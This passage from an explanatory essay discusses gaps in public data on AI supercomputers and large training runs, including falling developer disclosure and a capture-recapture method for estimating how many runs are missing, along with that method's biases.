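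Coverage varies between companies, sectors and types of hardware because some owners publish much more than others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* still describes the overall distribution as broadly representative. It finds that companies own most AI supercomputer capacity, and that the United States has the largest share, followed by China. The order of the two countries is probably right, but their exact shares are less certain. If Chinese owners have become more secretive than American ones, China's share would look too small, and nobody could detect the error from the dataset alone.

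### Less to work from

The model database depends even more on what developers choose to publish, and the leading ones publish less than they used to. In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the parameter count, the amount of training data and the training compute, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI withheld all three from its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Meta still published enough about Llama 3.1 in 2024 for anyone to calculate its training compute, but companies that don't release their models' weights have less reason to publish such details.

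The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in May 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, and companies were especially secretive about training data and training compute. Part of the fall may be because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies. The secrecy about compute still matters, because anyone compiling a list of large training runs needs to know how much compute each run used.

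It is unclear how many of the closed models released in 2026 have usable compute estimates from outsiders. Newer training methods have also made estimating harder. A developer may spend much of its compute on reinforcement learning or on generating training data, so someone who knew a model's size and the length of its main run could still underestimate the total. New York will require reports at release, but they don't have to include training compute.

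If these estimates disappear first for the most advanced models, the database will become least reliable for the models a regulator most needs to track. A chart of known training compute might level off because companies had stopped disclosing their largest runs.

### Estimating how many runs are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists can sometimes show roughly how many items are missing from both. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check how many have marks. If half of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

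For two lists, the estimate is:

total ≈ (entries on list A × entries on list B) / entries on both

Suppose one researcher uses papers and company announcements to list 40 large training runs from a given year, and another uses permits, satellite images and news about chip purchases to list 30. Twenty runs appear on both lists. The first list includes two thirds of the runs on the second, so it probably covers about two thirds of all runs. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30 / 20, or 60. The two lists contain 50 different runs, which leaves about ten that neither researcher found.

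The arithmetic assumes that being on one list doesn't make a run any more or less likely to be on the other. This is unlikely to hold for training runs. Companies that announce their models also tend to talk about their data centres, and secretive companies may hide both their models and their chips.

Suppose the true total in the example was 100, because another 40 runs were secret and could not appear on either list. The researchers would still have lists of 40 and 30 runs with 20 in common, so they would still estimate 60. The estimate would include the ten open runs that both lists missed, but none of the 40 secret ones. Even if a few secret runs leaked, the estimate would stay too low as long as the same companies were hard to find by both routes.

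Other errors push the estimate up. A researcher may miss a match if one list uses a product's public name and the other uses an internal code name. Missing five of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80. Two lists would also have too few entries in common if they covered different places, for example if one had mainly American runs and the other mainly Chinese runs. With so few large runs each year, a handful of mistakes can change the result substantially.

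The method works better when the lists come from very different sources. For example, the European Commission could compare its confidential notifications, which might include models whose compute was never published, with Epoch's database, which might include models that developers failed to report. A third list, perhaps from electricity records or whistleblowers, would help show whether the first two tend to miss the same companies. None of these lists would reliably include a developer that told nobody and trained on its own chips.

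Chip sales offer a partial check on that kind of secrecy, because a manufacturer's revenue is harder to hide than a developer's training runs. If two lists suggested that researchers had found five sixths of all large runs, but the clusters they knew about held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, they would have to explain what the rest was used for. Much of it would be serving users or training small models, but some could be training large models they had missed.
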